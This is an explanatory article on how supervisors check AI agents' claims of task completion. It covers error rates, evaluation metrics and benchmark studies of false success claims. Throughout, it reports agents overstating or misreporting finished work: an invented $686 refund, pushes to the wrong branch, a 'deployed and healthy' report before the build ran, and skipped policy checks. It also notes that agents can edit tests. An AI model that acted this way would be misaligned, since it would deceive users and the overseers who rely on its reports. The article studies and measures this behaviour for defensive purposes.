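# How supervisor models judge whether an AI agent has finished its task, and what accepting a false "done" costs

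## What a supervisor decides when an agent says it is done

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database query or a payment function, reads the results and chooses its next step. Eventually it stops and reports that the task is complete. Another part of the software, the supervisor, then decides whether to close the case, start whatever work depends on it, send the agent back, or call a person. The agent under the supervisor is the worker. A supervisor can be as simple as a search for the word "done" in the worker's last message. It can also be a second language model, a classifier trained on past runs, or a test of the finished product.

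*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that told a customer it had changed the reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card. The airline's database held no such refund. The paper studies runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer makes requests and an agent handles them with tools. When a run ends, a program compares the state of the system with the state the task required. That comparison is the ground truth for whether the agent completed the task, and it doesn't depend on what the agent said.

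The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the worker's messages, its actions and what the environment returned. A done signal is any message, function call or status field that indicates a task is complete, such as the sentence about the refund. Since no refund existed, that sentence was also a false claim (Advani's term is "false success").

### The supervision loop

The benchmark only grades the agent after the run is over. An airline that put the same agent to work under a supervisor would have a loop of roughly this kind:

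1. The worker acts. It looks up the reservation, calls booking and payment functions, and writes to the customer.
2. A done signal appears, here the sentence that reports the refund.
3. The supervisor reads some evidence about the run. This may be the closing message alone, or it may extend to the database.
4. The supervisor picks one action label from a fixed set.
5. The software carries out the label, and the run either ends or returns to step 1.

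Some systems skip step 2 and check after every turn whether the task is done. LangChain says that in its coding agent, Deep Agents Code, a grader compares each follow-up turn with the goal's acceptance criteria until the work is done. The supervisor in such a system decides many times per task, mostly while the work is still unfinished.

A common set of labels for the supervisor's decision is CONTINUE (keep working), VERIFY (gather more evidence first), RETRY (attempt the task again), ESCALATE (hand the case to a person) and DONE. Names differ between systems. In Papercup's *How the harness works*, the documentation of a small agent project, one label starts a worker on a feature and another sends a feature to a validator. Three others, CHECKPOINT, ESCALATE and DONE, stop the program. CHECKPOINT and ESCALATE also leave a file behind and return an error code, so that a person knows to look.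 DONE returns exit code 0, which by convention means success.

DONE therefore differs from every other label in what happens after a mistake. If the supervisor wrongly picks RETRY in the refund case, the worker tries again and the supervisor can review the result. If it wrongly picks DONE, the case closes, any step that depends on the refund begins, and the supervisor has no later round in which to notice the error, so the customer discovers it on a card statement. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the same distinction among the five states in which its system can stop. It says that "Only DONE asserts anything about the artifact", where the artifact is whatever the worker was supposed to produce. HALT means that the worker used up its attempts, ERROR that the checker could not reach a verdict, PAUSE that a person's approval is outstanding, and KILLED that someone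 shut the system down.

Because DONE is final and the other labels mostly are not, a small error rate grows over a long run. Suppose that a supervisor wrongly accepts unfinished work with probability *a* each time it looks, that its errors are independent, and that the work stays unfinished for *k* looks. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is then

1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*.

With *a* at 5 percent and *k* at 10, that comes to 40 percent. Bhardwaj and colleagues make the general point that the risk of wrong acceptance compounds when a worker can try repeatedly against the same check. The calculation assumes that the supervisor's verdicts are independent. The true figure would usually be lower, because a supervisor that reads nearly the same evidence twice will often reach the same verdict. But anyone who quotes a supervisor's error rate has to say whether it is per decision point or per task,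 since in this example 5 percent per decision point becomes 40 percent per task.

### What a supervisor can read, and who controls it

Four kinds of evidence come up repeatedly, and they differ in how far the worker can shape them.

| Evidence | Who controls it | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Closing message | The worker writes all of it | Reports a $686 refund |
| Trajectory | The worker writes the messages and chooses the actions; the environment supplies the results | Contains the closing message and everything before it |
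| Record of tool calls | The worker chooses the calls; the harness logs them; the tools supply the replies | Shows whether the worker called a refund function, and what came back |
| Final state | The environment holds it; the worker can change it only through its tools | Contains no refund |

The agent's closing message is the easiest evidence to read and the weakest, because an agent can write the same sentence whether or not it has paid the refund. The record of tool calls is better evidence, but it is more reliable for disproving a claim than for confirming one. If a refund requires a certain function and the log has no call to it, the claim is false. If the log does have the call, the claim may still be false, because the payment system may have refused or the amount may be wrong. The final state shows whether the task was done, provided that somebody knows what that state should be.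 A benchmark comes with the right answer for each task, but a live airline has no answer key and can often check only that the refund the agent mentions exists.

Some evidence looks more independent than it is. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email and payments, agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field. A program can read the field, but it holds the agent's own opinion. Advani found that two of the four agent designs in the published AppWorld runs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Requiring the agent to report more detail does not make the report independent. LangChain's *update_goal* takes a status of "complete" or "blocked" and requires a note with the evidence, but the agent writes that note too. The note is useful to a supervisor that checks it.

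The documentation for *Completion evaluator*, a third-party plugin from Nuko Nova Dynamics, says that sunk cost makes a model lean towards declaring an objective met after spending many turns on it. This is the designer's explanation, not a measured result. The designer proposes separating the completion condition from the worker's own account of its progress, and thinks this matters more than which model does the evaluating.

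A worker may be able to alter even the final state used to judge it. A coding agent with write access to a whole project, for example, can edit the tests along with the program. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore have the task's designer divide its files in advance. The worker may write only to the files it is supposed to produce. The rest, which include the checker's code and its reference data, are protected. A check that is protected in this way and does not rely on the worker's account of its work is called a gate.

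### A harness with no separate supervisor

DeepSeek Harness is the clearest documented case of a system in which the agent's own claim to be done determines whether its task counts as finished. A harness is the software that runs a model in a loop, supplies its tools and keeps its records. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door* (2026) reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released the harness in August 2026 as a developer preview under the permissive MIT licence.

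Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed the documentation for DeepSeek's harness, which includes a loop that pursues one fixed objective through a series of fresh workers, up to a maximum number of rounds. The developers describe completion as "worker self-declaration" and say that no independent evaluator decides whether the objective is complete; they have put off building one. Bhardwaj and colleagues found this limitation stated in four package documents and repeated in the instructions sent to the model with every request. An automated test checks that the wording stays in those instructions. Bhardwaj and colleagues built their own harness, so they have an interest in the contrast, but they credit DeepSeek for stating the gap openly. The package list in Socket's *@deepseek-ai/dsh-agent-spine-demo*, which reproduces DeepSeek's description of its standard agent as of 10 August 2026, is consistent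 with their account. It includes optional components that store a goal, let the model control it and drive the rounds of work, but no component that evaluates completion.

The harness does restrict who may declare a goal complete. Its goal tools accept the declaration only if a person has just given input that the host software confirms, or if the call comes from the exact round of work that the harness admitted for the current version of the goal. In the airline case, such a rule would establish that the right agent reported the refund at the right moment, but not that anyone paid it.

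DeepSeek says the harness also keeps an append-only session log of the model's instructions, reasoning, tool calls and their results. This log would give a supervisor good evidence, and developers could add a supervisor themselves because the harness lets them replace its loops. DeepSeek did not supply one in August, but that may change. kv.by's *DeepSeek выпустила десктопную версию Harness*, a Russian-language news report, describes a later version 0.2 with desktop applications and an interface that may still change.

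Bhardwaj and colleagues write that in the dominant agent frameworks a step ends when the agent's own output marks it as finished. They cite a count of 42 out of 70 open-source agent projects that use an unstructured agent loop, but this count describes how the projects organise control flow and does not show how many of them lack a separate check. Several widely available coding tools have such a check, or something close to it. According to FlowMCP's *Harness and `/goal`*, a user of Anthropic's Claude Code can set a completion condition with the command `/goal`, and a small, fast evaluator model confirms whether the agent has met it. LangChain's *goals and rubrics* lets the user choose which model grades a goal and how many times it may do so. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* calls the equivalent feature an "evidence-checked continuation loop" and tells users to write auditable completion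 criteria. The usefulness of any such check depends on its error rates, which need to be defined.

### Two ways to be wrong

A supervisor can make two kinds of error. It makes a false accept when it labels an unfinished task DONE, and a false reject when it gives a finished task any other label.

Of the 1,797 airline runs in Advani's data, 1,404 (about 78%) ended in the correct state and 393 (about 22%) did not. The table applies these rates to 100 runs and adds an invented supervisor that checks each run once.

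| | Task finished (78) | Task unfinished (22) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor says DONE (80) | 72 correct accepts | 8 false accepts |
| Supervisor says anything else (20) | 6 false rejects | 14 correct rejects |

If the supervisor believes the message about the $686, that run is one of the eight false accepts. The false-accept rate is the share of unfinished tasks that the supervisor calls done, which is 8 of 22, or 36 percent. The false-reject rate is the share of finished tasks that it calls unfinished, which is 6 of 78, or about 8 percent. Overall accuracy is 86 percent, but that figure doesn't show the difference between the two rates. A supervisor can also score well on accuracy without checking anything. One that always answered DONE would be right in 78 of the 100 runs but would catch none of the unfinished tasks.

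A false claim is the worker's error, and a false accept is the supervisor's. Many unfinished tasks involve no false claim, for example when the worker says it could not do what the customer wanted or passes the customer to a person. By Advani's count, 45 percent of the 22 failed airline runs, or about 10, ended in a false claim. All eight false accepts may well be among those ten, since an open admission of failure is hard to mistake for success. If so, the supervisor let through 36 percent of unfinished tasks and 80 percent of false claims. A reader who sees only one of these figures will get the wrong idea of the supervisor.

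When a supervisor picks out one class of cases, precision is the share of its picks that are right, and recall is the share of the cases in that class that it finds. If the class is finished tasks, DONE has a precision of 72 in 80 (90 percent) and a recall of 72 in 78 (92 percent). If the class is unfinished tasks, as is usual for an alarm, the same supervisor's verdicts give a precision of 14 in 20 (70 percent) and a recall of 14 in 22 (64 percent).

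Many supervisors produce a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a run counts as suspect. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two unfinished airline runs (the positives) have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, where the 0.4 belongs to the refund run with its confident closing message, and three finished runs have scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Of the six pairs of one unfinished and one finished run, the unfinished run scores higher in all but one, the refund run against the finished run at 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

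A language model judge that answers yes or no can also be scored by AUROC if it reports its confidence. Advani asked each judge for a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. The suspicion score was the confidence when the verdict was "not completed" and one minus the confidence when it was "completed". The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.64 at telling false claims of completion from finished tasks.

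Unlike AUROC, precision and recall depend on the mix of runs as well as on the supervisor. In one of Advani's comparisons, two supervisors each flagged the most suspicious 10 percent of runs. A small classifier trained on the words in past runs caught 72 percent of the false claims, with a precision of 50 percent. The best judge caught 13 percent, with a precision of 58 percent. These figures cannot come from the same mix. The classifier's 5 correct flags per hundred runs made up 72 percent of the false claims, which implies about 7 false claims per hundred. The judge's 5.8 correct flags made up 13 percent, which implies about 45. With 45 false claims and only ten flags per hundred runs, even a perfect supervisor would catch no more than 22 percent. The gap in recall therefore exaggerates the classifier's lead. AUROC is a fairer comparison, and the classifier still scores well above the judge,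 with 0.83 on tasks it had not met in training against the judge's 0.64.

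## How often agents claim success they have not achieved

Published rates of false success claims range from 3 percent to more than 80 percent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between agents and between tasks, but much of it arises because researchers count different things as a claim and divide by different totals.

### What counts as a false claim

A claim is false if the worker gives a done signal when the ground truth shows that the task is unfinished at that moment, regardless of what the worker believed. An agent that misread a tool's reply makes the same false claim as one that never looked at the reply, and leaves the supervisor with the same problem.

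In an honest failure report, the agent admits that it did not finish. Advani also counts a transfer to a person, or a closing question such as "shall I proceed?", as honest, since neither claims a completed action. Other runs end with no claim, often because the agent ran out of time or steps. In the published AppWorld data, the agent stopped without writing a status in 3,120 of 8,190 runs. These runs are neither honest reports nor false claims, because nobody knows what the agents would have reported.

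A false claim is a deliberate lie only if the worker believes it is false and makes it to mislead. None of the studies in this section measures belief or intent. The closest evidence comes from Advani, who examined the reasoning that Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview wrote before its false claims. The model wrote at length that the requested action should have worked, but did not check whether it had. That looks more like poor reasoning than lying, although written reasoning is weak evidence of either.

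An agent can also reach the right end state by breaking the rules. Advani reports that Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" and found procedural violations in 27 to 78 percent of the successes recorded on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. Their examples include skipped policy checks and fabricated communications. The agent's claim of success is still true if the ground truth covers only the end state. But if an airline's definition of a completed refund includes checking the customer's identity, an agent that pays without the check and reports "done" is making a false claim.

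### Hard cases

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent assigned to update an existing pull request, a proposal to merge code into a project. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent had done everything it listed, but its claim was false because the pull request was unchanged.

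Another agent in the same data created four todo files and told the user that the number of pending todos had gone from 6 to 14, when the correct total was 10. If the task was to create the files, this is an inaccurate report about finished work, and a supervisor would be right to accept the task as done. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two other errors by their mechanism. An agent misreports its own execution if it says it sent an email after the email tool returned a failure, and it invents a fact about the world if it makes up a hotel's address after the lookup failed. Either error is a false claim of success if the user had asked for the email or the address.

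An agent can also claim success too early. One of the coding agents pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The health result was for an older version, and the new build had not started. The report might have become true a few minutes later, but a supervisor that closed the case on it would still have accepted unfinished work, so the right test is whether the task is finished when the done signal arrives.

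The most awkward case is when the environment itself gives false evidence. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) had agents return an item on a shopping site. In one version, the site answered the request with a forged success response and left the order unchanged. Gemini-3.1-Pro declared the run finished at its fifth step without opening the order's status. Its claim was false, but it can't fairly be called a lie. The agent could have discovered the problem, because Yin and colleagues admit a change to their benchmark only if its effects remain visible and a competent user can work around it.

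### Three denominators

Once a study has counted its false claims, it can divide them by three different totals:

- The number of failures. This gives the chance that an agent, having failed, says that it succeeded.
- The number of claims. This gives the chance that a done signal is wrong, which is what a supervisor needs to know when one arrives.
- The number of all runs. This gives the number of false claims to expect per hundred tasks.

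In the tau2-bench data, the rate of false success claims depends heavily on what it is measured against. Advani counted 616 false claims in 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed and 8,146 succeeded. The false claims amount to 36 percent of the failures but 6 percent of all runs. Their share of all success claims can only be estimated, because Advani labelled the closing messages of failures only. If every successful run also ended in a claim, 7 percent of the 8,762 claims were false. If only 80 percent of the successful runs did, the figure would be just under 9 percent.

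More generally, let *s* be the share of runs that succeed, *f* the share of failures that end in a claim, and *t* the share of successes that end in a claim. The share of claims that are false is then

(1 − *s*)*f* / ((1 − *s*)*f* + *st*).

In the tau2-bench data, *s* is 0.825 and *f* is 0.356. If the same agents were given harder tasks and succeeded only half the time, with *f* unchanged and *t* equal to 1, the share of success claims that are false would rise from 7 percent to 26 percent, even though the agents would be just as candid about their failures. A supervisor therefore cannot infer much about hard tasks from a share measured on easy ones.

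### Claims made in messages and reports

When the done signal is text, someone has to decide which sentences are claims. Advani used two lists of word patterns, one for assertions such as "successfully" or "your refund has been processed" and one for admissions such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a person. A failed run counts as a false claim if its closing message matches the first list and not the second. Another 361 failures matched both lists or neither, and Advani set them aside as ambiguous. A human reader confirmed 92 of 100 sampled false claims, so the positive labels are fairly good. The ambiguous group creates more uncertainty, because if all of it consisted of false claims, the rate would be 56 percent of failures instead of 36.

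The runs came from the benchmark's public leaderboard and covered eight models. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 percent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79 percent. The two Claude models were at about 30 to 35 percent, and the Gemini models and GLM-5 at about 40 to 50 percent. Each model's rate covers a different set of failures, because a strong model fails mostly on hard tasks while a weak one also fails on easy ones. Across the three customer-service domains, false claims made up 45 percent of failures in airline, 47 percent in retail, and only 3 percent (15 of 442) in telecom.

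*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher rate for command-line work. Kimi K3, running in a harness that the researchers assembled from the openJiuwen framework, failed 45 of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of difficult command-line tasks. The researchers reviewed the 45 failures by hand. In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement. That is 78 percent of failures, measured with one model, one harness and one run per task.

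In three of the 35, the agent noticed a discrepancy while testing its own work, attributed it to something outside the product, such as a defect in its own test, and stopped. In all three, the official test failed on exactly the item the agent had dismissed. These are the closest that any of the studies comes to showing an agent with evidence against its own claim, though the agents may well have believed their explanations.

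Yang and colleagues studied working developers' conversations with coding agents, where no hidden test exists. They compared 435 work reports from a collection called SWE-chat with the agents' earlier actions and tool results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37 percent), and three or more in 57 of those. This figure is not comparable with the 36 percent from tau2-bench because it counts reports with any unfaithful statement about the work, including details like the miscounted todos, and many of those reports may describe work that succeeded. It also counts statements that go further than the records support, which may turn out to be true.

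To classify unfaithful claims, they used a separate sample of cases in which a user had challenged the agent and the agent had conceded. They sorted 339 claims into four categories with eleven subtypes, and some claims belong to more than one.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69%) | Not everything is done (110); fails under a promised condition (71); an intermediate result stands in for proof that the whole works (56) |
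| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | Result of a check (21); what the agent did (13); quantities (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | Unsupported cause (25); wrong rule about how a tool behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version or state (12); wrong source (3) |

Overstated success is the category closest to a false claim. One agent replaced text boxes with dropdown menus and said "All changes are in place", but the page's inline controls still had text boxes. Another raised the default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the search page explicitly requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. A third tested a plugin against a mock client, where it started in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start without hanging, but it hung as soon as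 the user tried it.

In all three cases the agent had made a real change, so a supervisor that looks only for signs of activity, such as edited files or a passing test, would find them. The 69 percent figure should not be applied to unfaithful claims in general. Users are more likely to notice a broken feature than a wrong explanation, so a sample of challenged claims probably contains too many overstated successes.

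### Claims made through a command or a field

In AppWorld, an agent has to end a run by setting a status field, so researchers don't have to interpret its wording to tell whether it claimed success. Advani excluded the two agent designs that always reported success. In the other two, agents reported success in 1,425 (76 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status. Across four models that are now old, the rate ranged from 67 percent for LLaMA-3 to 89 percent for DeepSeekCoder.

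The 76 percent excludes the 1,042 runs in the two designs that stopped without a status. If all of those runs failed, false claims made up 49 percent of failures. The two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times altogether, and 71 percent of those claims were false, ten times the share for tau2-bench.

Two benchmarks of robot control use newer models and get very different results. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 tasks with simulated robot arms, such as building a house from a picture. An episode did not end when the agent reached the goal, and the agent never saw its score, so it had to judge for itself when to declare the task complete or give up. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 declared completion in 82.1 percent of its failed episodes, and Codex with GPT-6 Astra did so in 70.9 percent. Both agents succeeded in most episodes, so only 26.0 and 21.8 percent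 of all their completion claims were false.

In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also tested agents on simulated robot arms, with 25 tasks and three attempts at each. They told the agent to make a closing call when it had finished or could not go on, and the call had a field for stating whether the task had succeeded. Codex with GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 3 of its 20 failures, or 15.0 percent. Claude Opus 5 did so in 34.2 percent of its failures under the benchmark's own harness and 26.8 percent under Claude Code.

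The gap between those two harnesses disappears when we count only the failures in which Opus stated an outcome. It claimed success in 48 percent of these under either harness. Under Claude Code, more of the failed attempts reached a limit before Opus could state an outcome (18 of 41, against 11 of 38). Claude Sonnet 5 is an extreme case, with 70 of its 75 attempts ending without an explicit claim, 69 of them at a limit. Its rate of false claims could therefore hardly be high, whatever its tendencies.

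Yin and colleagues ran each of 519 browser tasks twice, once on a normal website and once after a controlled change such as a decoy record, a server error or a false "Saved" message. On the changed websites, six agents read the page as text, and 54 to 85 percent of the runs they declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Three agents that worked from screenshots alone declared far fewer runs finished, and 65 to 94 percent of those had failed.

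The done signal in this study is looser than in the robot benchmarks, because an agent can end a run without claiming success. Yin and colleagues attribute 75 percent of the text-reading agents' failures to "belief failures", meaning that the agent ended the run while a required change was missing. Despite the name, their classifier does not examine what the agent believed. A narrower label comes closer to capturing false claims, because it requires a word such as "saved" or "done" in the agent's last reasoning. It covers 34 to 77 percent of each text-reading agent's classified failures. This label is still approximate, since "the form was not saved" would also match.

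The table compares the rates. Where a study does not report a share, the figure is calculated from its counts or percentages. An asterisk marks figures that assume the agent claimed success in every successful run.

| Study and agent | Done signal | Failures that end in a claim | Claims that are false | All runs that end in a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, tau2-bench | Wording of the closing message | 36% | 7%* | 6% |
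| Advani, AppWorld, two designs | Status "success" | 76% of those with a status | 71% | 41% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | Completion command | 82% | 26% | 25% |
| Bai and colleagues, Codex | Completion command | 71% | 22% | 20% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Success field in the closing call | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5, benchmark's harness | Success field in the closing call | 34% | 27% | 17% |
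| Lyu and colleagues, Opus 5 in Claude Code | Success field in the closing call | 27% | 27% | 15% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 | Final report | 78% | 66%* | 56% |
| Yin and colleagues, six text-reading agents, changed websites | Any declaration that the run is finished | About half to nearly all | 54–85% | About 36–85% |

### Why the rates differ

The way an agent can report failure may affect how often it falsely claims success. The strongest hint comes from GPT-6 Astra, which ran in Codex in both robot benchmarks and claimed success in 71 percent of its failures in RUIBench but 15 percent in CodeActionBench. The lower figure is based on only 20 failures, but its 95 percent confidence interval reaches only to about 38 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Both benchmarks let the agent admit failure. In RUIBench it had to choose between declaring the task complete and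 giving up, while in CodeActionBench it made the same call either way and filled in a field to say whether it had succeeded. Agents may be more willing to answer "no" in a field than to give up. This is conjecture, because the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, limits and camera tools, and neither study varied the reporting method alone.

A second possible cause of false claims is that the agent doesn't check the result before claiming success. Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 70 percent of its false claims without another observation after its last action, and Codex made 92 percent of its false claims this way. A separate judge confirmed that many of the failures were visible in images the agents had already received. Showing that skipping the check causes false claims would also require knowing how often the agents skip it before true claims.

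In one controlled comparison, Bai and colleagues added automatic checks that told the agent whether each grasp or placement had worked. The share of failures that ended in a false claim of success fell from 87.5 percent without checks to 81.2 percent with them, and to 75.0 percent when the system also retried failed actions. Working back from these percentages gives 14, 13 and 15 false claims, with 60 episodes for each version. The last percentage is lower only because the agents failed more often (20 times instead of 16).

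The reverse happened when they changed how the agent issued commands. The agent claimed success in 71 percent of its failures when it sent one action at a time, and in 86 percent when it wrote short programs that could check the scene as they ran. Yet false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 episodes, because the programs completed more tasks. Since the tasks and the agent stayed the same, the experiment does isolate an effect of the interface, mainly on how often the agent fails. Failures fell from 38 to 22, and failures without a completion claim fell from 11 to 3. Those without a claim can include runs that hit a limit as well as runs in which the agent gave up.

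Browser agents that met a forged success message failed 70 percent of the time. The six text-reading agents failed 67 percent of the time across all the changes to the websites, so forged messages were not much worse than the average change. The paired design shows that the changes lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average. Yin and colleagues say that agents should respond to a forged message by reading the page again, but the design does not test whether rereading would reduce false claims.

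Checking again may also be useless if the agent repeats its own faulty check. The harness that Li and colleagues used prompts the agent to re-check every requirement before it finishes. This prompt appeared in 54 of 63 tasks and led to extra testing, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the six pairs of matched runs that they examined. In one task, the agent had to design a game console whose video output matched a reference exactly. It removed the last mismatch by comparing its output at one frame with its own model at a different frame. After the prompt, it spent seven more turns using the same comparison and again reported a perfect match. The official test found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. Six pairs are too few to dismiss such reminders, but this case shows why a re-check needs evidence that the agent did not construct.

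Harder tasks produce more failures, which raises the share of success claims that are false, even if agents admit failure at the same rate. In the browser study, four of the six text-reading agents declared 99 to 100 percent of runs on changed websites finished, so for them nearly every extra failure became a false declaration. Among AppWorld failures, however, the share with a false "success" fell from 88 percent on the easiest tasks to 70 percent on the hardest. Advani suggests that agents on easy tasks claim success after very little exploration, and failed easy runs with false claims did make fewer calls to the apps (23 on average, against 37 for honest failures). On the hardest tasks, runs with false claims were longer, with 51 calls against 34. The difficulty levels also contain different tasks, so these figures cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of work.

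The kind of work itself seems to affect how often agents falsely claim success. In AppWorld, 94.5 percent of failures in the music app ended in a false claim of success, compared with 65.2 percent in the shopping app. Advani's explanation is that a missing order is harder to overlook than an error in a task that mostly involves reading, but no experiment tested this.

The low telecom figure in tau2-bench may have a similar explanation. The simulated telecom customer can check and change the phone's state, so the customer may immediately correct an agent that wrongly says the problem is solved. In the airline and retail domains, only the agent can act on the system. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because tau2-bench has only one domain where the customer can check, and that domain differs from the others in other ways too. In telecom, 79 percent of failures ended in an honest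 report, which includes handing the customer to a person. Another possible explanation is that support agents hand over customers more often when they cannot repair a phone. Running the same telecom tasks with a customer who cannot see the phone's state would help separate the two explanations.

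## Finished tasks that are not recognised as finished

*Are We There Yet?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software for blind users, describes an agent that had to add a sheet to an Excel workbook. It added the sheet but never output the "done" that would have ended the run. Instead, it kept pressing the new-sheet button and filled the workbook with extra sheets. The study attributes 410 of 2,148 partly completed attempts (19 percent) to poor decisions about when to stop, though that count also includes agents that stopped too early or got stuck repeating an action.

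The Excel agent had reached the goal state but gave no done signal. This error, a missed finish, is the opposite of a false claim. The supervisor's corresponding error is the false reject, where it judges finished work to be unfinished. In both cases, the worker keeps working on a finished task. A supervisor that checks the workbook after every turn can catch a missed finish, but a harness that waits for the worker to declare it is done cannot.

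False rejects are hard to count properly because doing so requires a record of whether the task was finished at each step. *CANDID* (2026) compares two model-based supervisors for agents that operate a computer, and counts a rejected "done" as a mistake only if the run later ended in success. If a supervisor rejected a finished workbook and the agent then ruined it, the rejection would count as correct. By this measure, both supervisors rarely blocked a successful run, but they rejected only 26.3 and 15.2 percent of the "done" decisions in runs that failed.

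### Reaching the goal without reporting it

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that separates reaching a goal from reporting it. It has 1,000 tasks in simulated houses. At each step the agent sees one picture from its own viewpoint and can move, look up or down, act on an object at a chosen point in the picture, or end the run with a report. It gets no success or failure signal after an action. The report gives a status such as "success", "fail", "open" or "closed", and a program compares that status with the true state of the house. Half the tasks test one ability within 5 to 20 steps, such as walking up to a visible object or saying whether a microwave is open. The rest combine several abilities within 25 to 40 steps.

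Each model gets two scores. World completion, *W*, is the share of runs in which the goal state holds at the end. Benchmark success, *B*, is the share of all runs in which the goal state holds and the agent ended the run with a correct report. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B have almost the same *W*, at 40.4 and 39.9 percent, but their *B* differs by 19.7 points.

The table covers the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyse in detail. The last column, calculated from their counts, is the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success.

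| Model | *W* | *B* | Goal reached, no report | Goal not reached, success claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% | 0.7% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% | 1.4% | 43% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% | 4.2% | 59% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 25.2% | 21.1% | 6.0% | 87% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, thinking mode | 30.7% | 26.4% | 6.8% | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 36.2% | 10.7% | 38% |
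| Qwen3.6-27B | 46.7% | 37.8% | 15.4% | 31% |
| MiMo-Embodied-7B | 29.5% | 21.3% | 19.0% | 28% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.2% | 18.9% | 42.3% | 25% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% | 50.4% | 8% |

The difference between *W* and *B* includes runs with a wrong report as well as runs with no report. It covers 45 runs for GPT-5.4, only 4 of which had no report, and 225 for InternVL, 201 of which had no report.

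Models that miss few finished tasks tend to make many false reports of success. The four models that left 6 percent or fewer of their finished tasks unreported also reported success in at least 43 percent of their failures. None of the other six did so in more than 38 percent. Some of the four may miss few finished tasks because they are quick to report success regardless of the evidence. For every model, 65 to 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

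After reaching the goal, InternVL mostly kept moving around the house, while Gemini mostly reported that it had finished. Across the ten models, correct reports came on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the goal state first held, so Chen and colleagues conclude that agents fail to notice they have finished rather than notice late. The step limits weaken this conclusion somewhat. Some tasks allow only five steps, so a slow agent would often run out of steps before reporting, and the averages include only runs that ended in a correct report.

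Agents might also fail to recognise that a task is finished because obstacles use up their steps. To test this, Chen and colleagues added two signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. Neither signal shows whether the goal has been reached. Gemini's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 points, and its benchmark success rose by nearly as much (13.0 points). InternVL ran into fewer obstacles, 7.4 per run instead of 11.9, but ended just as many runs without a report. Qwen3.6-27B gained more in benchmark success (*B*, 12.1 points) than in reaching the goal (*W*, 8.0 points), so the extra information seems to have helped that model with reporting too. A single episode in *WorldLeague* (2026) points the same way. At its 41st decision, an agent with full feedback declared that an object had been placed, but with the feedback hidden it still had not verified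 the placement when it reached the limit of 52 decisions.

The wording of VIGIL's instructions doesn't explain the missing reports. The standard prompt warns agents not to claim success from appearances, but when the researchers removed this warning, the share of InternVL's runs that ended without a report went from 66 to 68 percent. They also recalculated the scores as if every run had ended with a report of "success". *B* rose from 17.4 to 29.1 percent for InternVL and from 18.9 to 28.9 percent for Qwen3-VL-32B. The other eight models did worse, partly because some tasks ask questions that "success" can't answer, such as whether a microwave is open. Accepting whatever state exists when time runs out therefore raises the scores of agents that seldom report, but lowers the scores of the others. These results come from one simulator, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a report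 may cause errors that a plain stop command would not.

### Scoring every patch in a coding run

In programming tasks, the equivalent of the goal state is a patch (the agent's changes to the code) that passes hidden tests. A normal benchmark runs these tests only on the final patch. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the patch after every step and later tested each distinct version. Most of their runs used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, or its multilingual counterpart. In successful runs with two open models, a median of 35 to 60 percent of the steps came after the first correct patch. The figure was 54 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36 percent for GPT-6 Luna. Agents spent about half or more of these steps on tests and other checks, and most of the rest on reading files.

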